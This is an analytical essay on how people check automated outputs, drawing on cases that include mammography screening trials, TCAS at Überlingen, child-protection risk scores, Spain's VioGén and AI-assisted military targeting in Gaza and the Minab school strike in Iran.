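Suppose two radiologists read the same image, each misses 20% of cancers, and a flag from either leads to further tests. If their misses were independent, both would miss only 4% of cancers. But some cancers do not show up on the image. If these account for half of each reader's misses, or 10% of all cancers, two separate readings would miss about 11%. If the second radiologist saw the first one's verdict and adopted it half the time, they would miss about 16%. Keeping the readings separate helps a great deal with cancers that one reader overlooked, but not with cancers that do not show up on the image.

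The second reading also doubles the work. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers tested whether AI could replace most second readings. They randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, as Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) explains. In the other group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

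The main results appeared in January 2026. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) compared the rates of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that were found before the next round or within two years.

| Measure | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
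| Cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial met its aim of showing that screening with AI would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%. It does not establish that interval cancers fell, because the confidence interval for the 12% reduction reported in headlines runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The higher detection rate is firmer evidence of a benefit. Earlier results showed a 44% reduction in reading work, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

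MASAI is strong evidence that one radiologist with good software, plus a second for the riskiest images, can match two radiologists without it. The trial provides little evidence on whether radiologists should judge before seeing the AI's output. The software both determined how many people would read each image and helped them read it, and the results do not separate these two effects. The trial also had no group of radiologists who used the same software but recorded their own verdict first. Such a group might have caught more of the software's mistakes or, like the veterinary radiologists, ignored more of its good advice.

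### Tests with language models

Making users judge first or wait has worked less clearly in recent experiments with language models. In two experiments from 2026, users who had to do so were not clearly better at catching wrong outputs than users with ordinary access to the AI.

Ghosh and colleagues gave 214 people five office writing tasks. For each task, an AI presented a plan and a draft based on it. The researchers had planted an error, such as a missing step, in three of the plans. After a first look, one group had to identify the assumptions behind steps in the plan. A second group had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed. A third group was asked to do both, and a fourth was asked to do neither.

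People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed plans, but the difference was clear only in comparison with people who considered changes, not with those who had no prompt. A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, found that the assumptions prompt lowered the odds of a correct assessment compared with no prompt. Because the two analyses gave conflicting results, the experiment is poor evidence that either prompt helps. People who had to answer both prompts rated them as the most helpful, although they were not clearly more accurate than anyone else.

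Timing may be part of the reason. Buçinca and colleagues' designs hid the suggestion at first, whereas Ghosh and colleagues' prompt appeared only after participants had read the plan and the draft and rated how ready they were, so the AI's answer may already have anchored them.

In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) restricted some participants' access to an ordinary chatbot at the start. They asked 398 people to write a short essay on the four-day working week, using summaries of four sources. One group worked without AI, and another had the ordinary chatbot. A third group began with a chatbot that gave guidance but would not write text for them, and got the ordinary version once they had written down a position and an argument for it. A fourth group also began with the guiding chatbot, but each person got the ordinary version after the time it had taken someone in the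 third group to unlock it.

Everyone then judged eight AI-written passages about the same sources, without AI help. Half the passages misreported the evidence or drew a conclusion that did not follow from it.

| Access to AI while writing | Flawed passages spotted and correctly diagnosed | Minutes spent judging passages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 38.3% | 22.2 |
| Unlocked by the person's own work | 44.2% | 17.4 |
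| Unlocked after a set time | 44.7% | 20.3 |

The differences in spotting flaws could be due to chance. People who had to do their own work first judged the passages faster, probably because they already knew the sources better. But they had spent almost five minutes longer on the essay, so their total time was the same as with the ordinary chatbot.

The timed group illustrates a problem with a simple delay, which cannot make people use the time to think. Sixty of the group's 94 members got access to the ordinary chatbot before they finished. By then, 38 of the 60 had not written down a position and a supporting argument, and 16 had written nothing. The comparison with this group is less reliable than the others because the researchers recruited it later and a software fault meant that 14 people never got their scheduled access.

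Su and colleagues also cite an experiment by Zhi and colleagues (2026) in which early access to a language model improved critical thinking when people were short of time but could impair it when they had enough. Requiring everyone to answer before getting help could therefore do harm in an emergency.

### When the AI sometimes gives no advice

A system can also make people think for themselves by withholding advice on some cases. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 people make eight financial decisions, answering each one before seeing an AI's response. The AI gave one group no advice on two randomly chosen decisions and gave the other group advice on all eight. The researchers then measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, when both groups received advice.

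Among people who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance, acceptance was 53.3% in the group with the silences and 38.2% in the other group. Among everyone else, acceptance was 68.1% with the silences and 73.4% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

Accepting the advice more often did no harm here because the advice was always sound, but it would be dangerous with a system that makes mistakes. The researchers had told participants that the AI would give advice only when it predicted that the advice would help, although it withheld advice at random. Describing a real system this way could lead experts to trust its confident errors more. Users might also take a lack of advice to mean that nothing is wrong, as Skitka's students did when their aid failed to flag an event.

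### Using friction where it is worth the time

People may stop responding to a forcing design once they are used to it, and the experiments described here were too short to test this. Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' study, for example, finished in about 15 minutes, while a claims reviewer might face the same pause 150 times a day for years.

People will probably tire of confirmation pop-ups, judging by evidence from related situations. Wolczynski and colleagues cite research on alert fatigue, in which doctors accept fewer recommendations from clinical software as the number of recommendations grows. They also cite a study of a hospital where radiologists in two of three departments stopped considering AI results because reconciling them with their own judgement was too demanding. In their own experiment, self-described experts who always received advice began accepting less of it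 within eight decisions, even though it was always right.

Pauses also add time to every case. For the six reviewers with 1,000 cases a day, a 30-second wait on each would use 8.3 of their combined 48 hours. In that time they could do about 16 full checks of 30 minutes, which would catch two or three errors if they chose doubtful outputs to check. The wait would be a better use of time if it helped them catch more than three of the day's 50 errors. That is plausible when the mistake is visible on the screen, as it was in the meal photos, but full checks are much better when it isn't.

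Buçinca and colleagues suggest using cognitive forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. Limiting the wait to the 200 doubtful outputs would cut the total waiting time to 1.7 hours, and users might take longer to get used to the wait if they saw it less often.

Choosing which cases should require a pause is difficult. If the system requires one only when its own confidence is low, users won't have to pause before accepting its confident errors. They may also learn to assume that an output without a pause is safe. Choosing cases by their stakes is better because an organisation can define the stakes in advance, without relying on the system. It could require users to give their own answer before seeing any recommendation to strike a building or arrest someone, however confident the system is. Adding the same step to a few randomly chosen routine cases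 would make users less likely to treat its absence as a sign of safety.

In high-stakes cases, users often have to wait anyway. In the tank example, fetching the drone's view takes 15 minutes. The software could request the view as soon as it detects the vehicle and hide its label until the view arrives. Meanwhile, the commander could record what the image seems to show and what evidence would settle the question. This would add little or no delay, and the commander would have new information to consider when the wait ended.

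The drone operator should not see the label either. An operator asked to confirm a tank is biased toward seeing one, just as a witness told whom the software picked is biased toward that person. The operator should receive only the location and report what is there.

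## What to do when the second source contradicts the machine

Suppose the software gives the commander an 85% score for "tank", but the drone operator, who has not seen the software's label, reports a tractor. If this disagreement doesn't affect what happens next, the 15 minutes it took to get the drone's view were wasted.

### Settling the procedure in advance

An armed force can decide five things before the first conflict arises:

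- How the commander learns of it. The screen should show the operator's report beside the software's label and mark the two as contradictory. Merging them into a single lower score, such as "tank, 60%", would hide the disagreement.
- What happens in the meantime. Here the default would be to hold fire and keep the drone overhead.
- Who decides. This has to be a named person whom the staff can reach in the time available.
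- What further evidence to seek. Staff should first compare times and places, because both reports may be right if a tank left and a tractor arrived. If that doesn't explain the conflict, they need a third source that shares data with neither of the first two.
- What to record. The file should contain both reports, the decision, the reason for it and, once someone finds out, what the vehicle really was.

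### How the costs of error set the default

Let q be the probability, after both reports, that acting is right. W is the loss from acting wrongly, and D is the loss from holding back when action was right. Acting has the lower expected loss only when q × D > (1 − q) × W, which rearranges to

q > W / (W + D)

In the earlier example of 1,000 sites, a flagged site that the independent check contradicts has a 20% chance of being military. Suppose bombing a civilian site does 100 units of harm and delaying an attack on a military one does 10. Attacking then does less expected harm than waiting only if the chance that the site is military exceeds 100/110, or about 91%. A flagged site that the check confirms meets that threshold, at 95%, but an unchecked one (69%) and a contradicted one (20%) do not, so the default is to wait.

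D is small in this example because the force can usually still attack an hour later, whereas nobody can undo a strike. The relevant loss comes from waiting for more evidence, and it may be far smaller than the loss from never acting.

At a child-protection hotline, the balance of harms may be reversed. If ignoring a child in danger does 100 units of harm and an unnecessary visit does 10, a visit is justified once the probability of danger exceeds about 9%, so the default in a conflict is to investigate. The cautious choice under the formula is to act here, but to do nothing in the previous case. A rule of always following the human, or always following the machine, would get one of these cases wrong.

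### Opposite orders above Überlingen

When two aircraft are on a collision course, waiting is as dangerous as a wrong turn. Airliners therefore carry TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft and issues an order to climb or descend when there is a risk of collision. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that their orders are in opposite directions.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing freighter with two pilots were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich was covering two workstations alone and dealing with a third aircraft. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation agency BFU, reconstructs the final minute before the collision.

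| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the order to the Tupolev |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports a TCAS descent, but the controller does not hear it |
| 8 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster |

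The Tupolev's copilot, who had no assigned role on that flight, pointed out the TCAS order to climb. The pilot in command answered, "He is guiding us down." The copilot asked, "Descend?" and later repeated the order, but the crew kept descending, and all 71 people on the two planes died.

The collision happened because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. The BFU judged that the controller's order, though late, would have worked if TCAS had not reacted. The collision would also not have occurred if both crews had obeyed TCAS, according to a passage of the report quoted in MiGFlug's *Überlingen*.

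The written guidance was contradictory. The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS order but also described air traffic control as the basic means of avoiding collisions. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control. The procedures of ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, left pilots free to use their best judgement. Since 1997, ICAO's training objectives had called for pilots to follow TCAS in exactly this conflict, as the agency pointed out in a letter (ICAO, 2002), but those objectives did not govern how crews flew.

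In October 2002 the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS whatever the controller had ordered. ICAO changed its rules in November 2003, according to MiGFlug. The European version, in UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, covers most of the steps of a conflict procedure:

- Pilots follow the TCAS order at once, even against the controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction.
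- They tell the controller as soon as their workload allows.
- After that report, the controller does not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew reports "clear of conflict".
- The crew then returns to the controller's original clearance.

Giving TCAS priority makes sense for reasons that seldom apply elsewhere. The two TCAS units coordinate their orders, the controller may not know what those orders are, and pilots at night cannot judge another aircraft's height and speed well enough to do better. These reasons do not apply to a commander who has an hour to decide about a disputed target.

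A clear rule helps only if crews follow it. EUROCONTROL (2007), the European air traffic organisation, describes two crews who both followed TCAS in a conflict like the one at Überlingen and passed 1,080 feet apart vertically. In another near miss, reported by Learmount, a Boeing 767 crew followed the controller instead of TCAS and came within 400 feet of the other aircraft's altitude.

Crews may often fail to follow TCAS orders. Drozdowski and Michalski (2020), in *What's Going On Up There?*, used a year of European radar data to check how crews responded. Within eight seconds, crews had complied with only 38% of first orders and were moving in the opposite direction in 34% of cases. Within 12 seconds, compliance rose to 55% and opposite movement fell to 18%. These measurements are imprecise because radar data can lag by up to three seconds. Most of the orders were also to level off, often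 when the aircraft were already properly separated, so the low compliance does not mean that most crews were close to a collision.

Pilots report far better compliance. In a survey of 3,800 pilots, EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA Not Followed* found that crews did not follow 15% of orders, most often because they could see the other aircraft. ICAO warns that the aircraft they see may not be the one that triggered the order, so this is a poor reason. EUROCONTROL recommends regular simulator training with unexpected conflicts. The Tupolev's crew had never practised TCAS orders in a simulator.

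### Child-protection workers and a faulty score

People with more time and better evidence can often resolve a conflict case by case. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide which calls to investigate. Since August 2016, they had seen a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would later be removed from home or be the subject of another call. They could also use what the caller told them and the county's records. If the predicted risk of removal was high enough, the software marked the call for "mandatory" investigation, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

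The county later discovered that some live database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the software had calculated some scores from incorrect inputs. The researchers could recalculate the scores and compare them with what workers had seen. This was a rare natural test, since it would be unethical to deliberately show child-protection staff false scores. The data covered 11,802 calls between January 2015 and December 2017, including a period before the tool was introduced.

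Workers followed the wrong scores less often than the right ones:

- Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the rest.
- They investigated 66% of all calls marked mandatory, but 57% of those that the fault had wrongly marked.
- Calls that should have been marked mandatory were about as likely to lead to an investigation when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low.

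After the tool was introduced, the share of calls investigated rose from 58% to 71% among those that deserved the mandatory mark and stayed at about 45% overall, so they were not simply ignoring the tool.

The records were a useful check because the fault affected the queries, not the records. An error in a family's record could have misled both the worker and the software. Workers may also have limited the effect of a wrong score without noticing it was wrong, by forming a view from the call and the records and giving the score only some weight.

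The researchers mainly compared workers' decisions with the corrected score, which is itself only a prediction, but the investigation results support the same conclusion. Among investigated calls in the 11-to-15 band, more than half of those with scores that were too low led to services for the family, against 15% of the others. Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. Most of the errors were small.

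Because the study was retrospective, it cannot show what made the difference. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers benefited from access to the records, time to inspect them, and experience deciding without a score. New staff who have always had the score might do worse.

### Scores that Spanish police seldom changed

Spain's VioGén system estimates the risk that a woman who has reported domestic violence will be attacked again. Police use the risk level to choose protection measures, which range from occasional checks to an alarm button and closer monitoring. The system had about 110,000 active cases in September 2026 (Baena, 2026, *En España hay 111.166 casos activos y supervisados de víctimas de violencia*).

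Police officers using Spain's VioGén system can raise the risk level if they see a greater danger, but they reportedly keep the automatic result in 95% of cases. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* attributes this figure to a 2014 study. The figure also appears in an external audit by the consultancy Eticas (2024), though The Markup's *Police Are Looking to Algorithms to Predict Domestic Violence* (2022) notes that Eticas had limited data. Spanish officials gave about the same figure in a New York Times investigation, published in The Star as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). The officials may have been repeating the 2014 study, so these reports do not necessarily confirm the figure independently.

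The Times also reported that, since 2007, current or former partners had killed at least 247 women whom VioGén had assessed. A judicial review of 98 of these killings found that the system had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. Those ratings were tragically wrong, but the count does not measure how often officers left a rating unchanged despite evidence of greater danger. If most women receive a low rating, many killings could be in that group even when the system ranks risk fairly well.

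A 95% acceptance rate doesn't prove that officers defer too much, because they should accept most scores if most are right. The Allegheny study is more informative because the researchers could isolate cases where the score was wrong. A similar test of VioGén would take cases with the same score and compare how often officers raised the risk level for women who later suffered violence and for women who did not.

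Since January 2025, Spanish police have used a new protocol and a new version of the software, which no longer include the lowest of the five risk levels, "no risk appreciated", according to the trade union confederation CCOO. A woman whom the software rates too low now gets at least the protection for low risk, even if no officer intervenes. Borraz (2026) reports in *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* that in December 2026 the interior ministry was preparing another protocol for the next government to introduce, with new risk factors based on an analysis of dozens of murders and attempted murders. Better risk factors should reduce wrong scores, but they don't give officers any new reason to challenge those that remain.

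### Why people avoid overriding

Users weigh the consequences for themselves as well as for the people affected. Suppose an officer who overrides a score that proves right gets 10 units of blame, while one who accepts a score that proves wrong gets only 1, because the software made the same mistake. By the formula above, an officer who wants to minimise blame should override only when more than 91% sure that the score is wrong. But if leaving a woman unprotected is ten times worse than protecting her unnecessarily, the organisation might want an override at 9%.

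Fear of blame can also discourage people from following the machine. The TCAS manufacturer's guide, which the BFU quotes, warned that crews might hesitate to obey TCAS because of "fear of later scrutiny by authorities". Before the rule changed, the controller's order was the official instruction, and a pilot who disobeyed it might have to justify doing so. People are likely to follow whichever source is easier to defend afterwards, so a clear default protects those who follow it.

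If accepting an output takes one click and overriding it takes a ten-minute form, users with a long queue are likely to accept doubtful outputs. Targets for cases closed per hour give them even more reason to avoid the form. A target for agreement with the system is worse, because it penalises users for the disagreements that the check should reveal.

Making it harder to override the system can be justified when the added difficulty matches the harm a wrong override could cause. Allegheny required approval only for declining a call marked mandatory, where a mistake could leave a child in danger. Workers still declined about a third of those calls, so the requirement did not make the mark binding in practice.

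Someone who notices a problem may lack the authority to act on it. The Tupolev's copilot questioned the descent twice but had no role in the cockpit and could not change the decision. Where holding back is the safe default, an organisation could let anyone who sees a contradiction trigger a hold that only a named senior person can lift. A junior analyst could then pause a strike without having to persuade a commander first.

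### When overrides make decisions worse

Making it easier to override the system also makes it easier to override correct outputs. In a yes-or-no decision, each override either corrects an error or creates one, so overriding improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are right. Suppose a system gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong, and users override 100 outputs, correcting 30 errors but overturning 70 correct answers. Errors rise from 50 to 90. The overrides could still be worthwhile, but only if each error corrected would have done at least 2.3 times as much harm as each error created.

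De-Arteaga and colleagues cite several reasons for concern about human overrides. In some studies, people overrode predictions even when these were highly reliable. Judges in Kentucky overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, which helped widen the racial gap in detention. Judges in Maryland tended to accept sentencing recommendations that were mistakenly lenient for violent offences, but to discount those that were mistakenly harsh. VioGén's developer, Juan José López-Ossorio, also argues in an ABC News report that the tool reduces biases arising from professionals' subjective judgement. A later section examines whether human overrides improve accuracy overall.

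One remedy is to make users give a reason for accepting an output as well as for overriding it, so that both choices take similar effort. The reason should name the evidence, such as "drone view at 14:05 shows a gun barrel". "Agree with system" or, for an override, "gut feeling" would add nothing. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which making people accountable reduced automation bias, but that supports this rule only indirectly. Users could also soon learn to paste in stock phrases.

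Writing reasons for 1,000 cases a day, at two minutes each, would take 33 of the six reviewers' 48 daily hours. The organisation could require written reasons only for high-stakes decisions, cases where the sources conflict and a small random sample of the rest.

Records of why users overrode the system become more useful once staff add what later turned out to be true. Managers can then see which kinds of override tend to be right and adjust how much freedom users have to make them. Several similar overrides may also point to a fault in the system. In Allegheny, such records might have shown that workers repeatedly found family histories that the low scores did not reflect.

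## Target verification in Gaza and in the Minab school strike

Decision-support systems let armed forces attack far more targets in a day than their staffs could previously prepare. For attacks in Gaza and Iran, journalists and investigators have tried to establish what officers checked between receiving the software's output and attacking. The law of armed conflict requires a check at that point but does not specify how it must be done or how long it must take.

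### What "everything feasible" covers

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires people who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military, and to call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. If there is doubt about whether a school or another normally civilian building has a military use, Article 52 requires them to treat it as civilian. Israel, the United States and Iran have not ratified the protocol, but the ICRC regards the duty to verify as customary law, which binds every state.

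States commonly take "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances of the time, including military ones. It is unclear whether those circumstances include the attacker's own schedule. The commander of the earlier team, with six reviewers and 1,000 proposed targets a day, could argue that only three minutes per target was feasible. A critic could reply that the commander could feasibly have limited the attacks to 96 targets and allowed half an hour to check each. The critic's reading fits the text better, because Article 57 binds the people who plan attacks, and they decide how many to plan. But the article sets no minimum time for checking, and a commander facing an enemy offensive may have little control over the pace.

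Feasibility also depends on the tools available. If software can compare 1,000 addresses with a public map in a few minutes, a commander can hardly call that comparison impractical. Faster analysis can therefore raise the legal standard while making careful human review harder.

The duty begins well before the final check of a target. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the UN war-crimes tribunal wrote that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating information about targets. One of the strikes it reviewed hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The CIA had picked the wrong building, and officers who consulted several databases to validate the target did not catch the mistake because none of the databases contained the embassy's current location.

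### Lavender and the 20-second review

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described a system called Lavender in *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew partner, *Local Call*. His sources were six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. They said that Lavender rated residents of Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war.

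One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, and handling dozens a day. The officers said the main check for low-ranking suspects was whether the target was a man, which a reviewer could tell from a recording of the person's voice. They said the army had allowed this after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90% correct.

If that rate held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 were on the list by mistake. The voice check could have removed few of them. Abraham's sources gave examples of people the system could confuse with militants: police and civil defence workers with similar communication patterns, people who shared a militant's name, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. A man in any of these groups would have passed the check. The sample may also have been an unreliable guide to the whole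 list. One officer said the number of people marked depended on the threshold staff set for counting someone as a Hamas operative. Lowering that threshold would probably have added more doubtful cases than the sample contained.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is a militant. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people the army could attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definition of a target.

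Officers can skip an independent examination that the rules require, so the reply does not settle how they worked. Outsiders cannot confirm the officers' account either. Six people described similar practices, which is better evidence than one account, but the figure of 20 seconds comes from one officer describing their own work, and other units may have taken longer. If the army kept records of how long reviewers spent on each target and which sources they opened, it could resolve much of the dispute by releasing them.

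### How a school stayed on the target list

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, at least one American missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab, according to an Associated Press investigation described in Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

Nobody has established a final death toll. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren, and that independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children. New Lines Institute's *The Legal Implications of Targeting a Girls' Elementary School in Iran* gives at least 175. Outlets also report the Iranian state media figure differently. Gulf News gives 168 people, most of them children, while The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings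 before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) gives 168 children and 14 teachers.

The school had once been part of a compound belonging to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound, according to The New Arab, and images from 2016 show a fence and a separate entrance for the school. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026). The school also had its own website and appeared on Google Maps.

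American databases still listed the site as military. The central one, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual data entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a tool that was not linked to the target database.

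Staff had several other chances to catch the mistake.

| Chance to catch the error | What reportedly happened |
|---|---|
| The analyst's note of 2019 | It never reached the people who prepared the strike |
| Later reviews of the building | Several took place, but nobody updated the database |
| Alerts in the targeting software to re-verify old intelligence | Officials ignored them for "expediency", three sources told CNN |
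| Target vetting, an optional check of the underlying intelligence | It is unclear whether US Central Command started it |
| Specialists in preventing civilian harm | None reviewed the site before the launch |
| The school's website and its entry on Google Maps | Human reviewers missed public information about the school |

The last row comes from a Semafor report summarised in *An AI Military Gap Opens Between the U.S. and Everyone Else*. The rest comes from Torpey, The Decoder and The New Arab, which relay investigations by larger news organisations. These are fewer independent sources than they seem. The Los Angeles Times report quotes the Defense Intelligence Agency's response to Bloomberg, so it is probably a reprint of Bloomberg's story. CNN separately reported that a surveillance tool had picked up the changes but the findings had not reached the database, though the same officials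 may have spoken to CNN and Bloomberg.

Lawyers, Guns & Money's *We Own the Minab Strike* (2026) quotes an early press account of the military's preliminary findings, according to which officers at Central Command created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. The missile seems to have hit those coordinates. A UN Human Rights Council fact-finding mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, and that neither a stray missile nor damage from the attack on the neighbouring base could explain the destruction.

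### How much the pace of the first day explains

American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Bloomberg's sources said this pace left less time for further confirmation. Target-list work that used to take hours took minutes.

Lack of time better explains a failure to verify a moving target than the failure to verify the Minab school. The building had been a school for years, and a reviewer could have checked it at any point before the war. Six reviewers could check 1,000 buildings in 11 working days, spending half an hour on each. Planners may have received the final list too late for such a review, but in that case they were partly responsible for the deadline.

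The military was also short of reviewers. Across the Defense Department, teams working to prevent civilian harm had shrunk by about 90% in recent years, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team had gone from ten to one. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, the programme behind the software, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism. As early as 2017, he could barely find people to fill targeting posts.

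More time would not have helped reviewers who kept looking at the same record. The imagery behind the strike was seven years old, according to a New York Times report cited by The Decoder. If so, it dated from about 2019, after the wall, pitch and playground markings had appeared. Officers may therefore already have had pictures showing these changes, although the military's images could have shown less than the commercial ones, and Semafor described the changes as subtle. Someone who expected a barracks could easily have taken a football pitch for part of one. A quick look at a public map would have given a second reader of the same picture a reason to doubt the label.

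### What investigators have published

The Pentagon had still not released its findings on the Minab school strike by 26 November 2026, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Officials had told Bloomberg in September that the full report had been nearly complete for months. President Trump had blamed Iran in March, but in May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, conceded that the military's inquiry "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

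The UN mission published its conclusions in September. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. In its view, the Americans "failed in [their] obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target and acted recklessly, knowing there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, which is not legally binding.

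The mission's finding about verification is easier to support than its finding about recklessness, because anyone can view the satellite images and school website that show what a check would have revealed. It is harder for outsiders to judge what American officers knew about the risk, and the mission wrote to Washington three times without receiving a reply. CNN's account of ignored warnings suggests recklessness, but a general alert that a record is old is different from a warning that a building might be a school.

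*When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026), a lawyer's analysis from March, argued that failing to keep intelligence current and verified before approving a strike on a fixed site is itself a breach of Article 57. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab Revisited* (2026) quotes the passage. The argument applies only where the attacker could have collected the information, and commercial satellites had already collected it at Minab.

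### Three accounts of the software's part

Palantir's Maven system helped identify targets in Iran, picked the unit best placed to strike each one, and proposed munitions and directions of attack, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Anthropic's language model Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

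At first, officials attributed the Minab strike to human error. According to Semafor, the reviewers had missed the changes in the images and the public information about the school.

Bloomberg's September investigation, citing officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review, attributed a larger role to AI. Planners had entered the Minab site into Maven with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Some staff at Central Command had relied too heavily on the system, and some expected it to flag stale records or contradictions in the intelligence. The officials listed this over-reliance as one of three failures, along with bad intelligence and outdated imagery.

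Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the company's contracts agreed that the government keeps primary responsibility for data quality.

These accounts are more compatible than they seem. People made the original mistake and failed to correct it. Maven may have worked as designed and still made the mistake harder to catch, if users took the absence of a warning to mean that the record had been checked. That would be an error of omission, like those Skitka's students made. At Minab the users apparently believed that the software was checking the intelligence, while its maker considered checking to be the government's job.

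CNN's sources said the Pentagon's target-development platform had alerts to re-verify old intelligence, which is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's sources, who said users wrongly expected Maven to provide such warnings. Both accounts could be true if the alerts were in a different program, or if they flagged old records but not contradictory ones. If the alerts were in Maven, the main failure was that users ignored the software rather than trusted it too much, and the remedy would be different. A published report would presumably settle this.

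### Testing the changes to Maven and target review

After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays further reporting by Bloomberg. The table compares the main changes with the two requirements.

| Reported change | Adds independent data? | Adds time to check? |
|---|---|---|
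| Maven re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies | Only if it looks beyond the original record | No, but it can direct reviewers to doubtful cases |
| Maven helps analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian | Depends on the data it uses | No |
| Analysts receive more open-source information | Yes, for mistakes in the official record | No |
| Staff review and refresh planned targets more thoroughly before a strike | Yes, if they collect new images or reports | Only if the strike waits for the result |

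Checking targets against open-source information is the clearest improvement. A school's website does not depend on a military database, so it can be right when the database is wrong. But a village clinic may have no website, a public map can also be out of date, and an enemy who knows that targeters consult the map could label a barracks as a school. Analysts would therefore do best to treat a civilian listing as a reason to hold the strike and check again, rather than as proof that the site is civilian.

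The automatic re-examination should be good at finding contradictions between documents. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies that human reviewers may have missed. That is promising, but the number of anomalies it missed would be more informative. Staff who once wrongly assumed that Maven checked the intelligence also now have some reason to assume so, and may look less carefully at anything the re-examination does not flag.

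None of the reported changes limits the number of targets or sets a minimum time for review, and new flags will add work. If Maven flagged 5% of 1,000 targets and each flag took half an hour to resolve, reviewers would need 25 hours, more than half the working hours a team of six has in a day. The staff best placed to do this work may no longer be there. In July, The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) described an unreleased Pentagon report on the department's centre for protecting civilians. According to the report, the centre had lost most of its staff, given up a database of records, and was building an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work.

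The most serious gap is that Maven cannot correct the military's official intelligence databases. If it flags a building as a probable school, an analyst can remove the building from that day's target list. But unless someone also changes the official record, the building is still listed there as a barracks, and the next planner who draws up a list from that record starts with the same mistake. The flag then has the same weakness as the analyst's 2019 note, which was accurate but stored in the wrong system.

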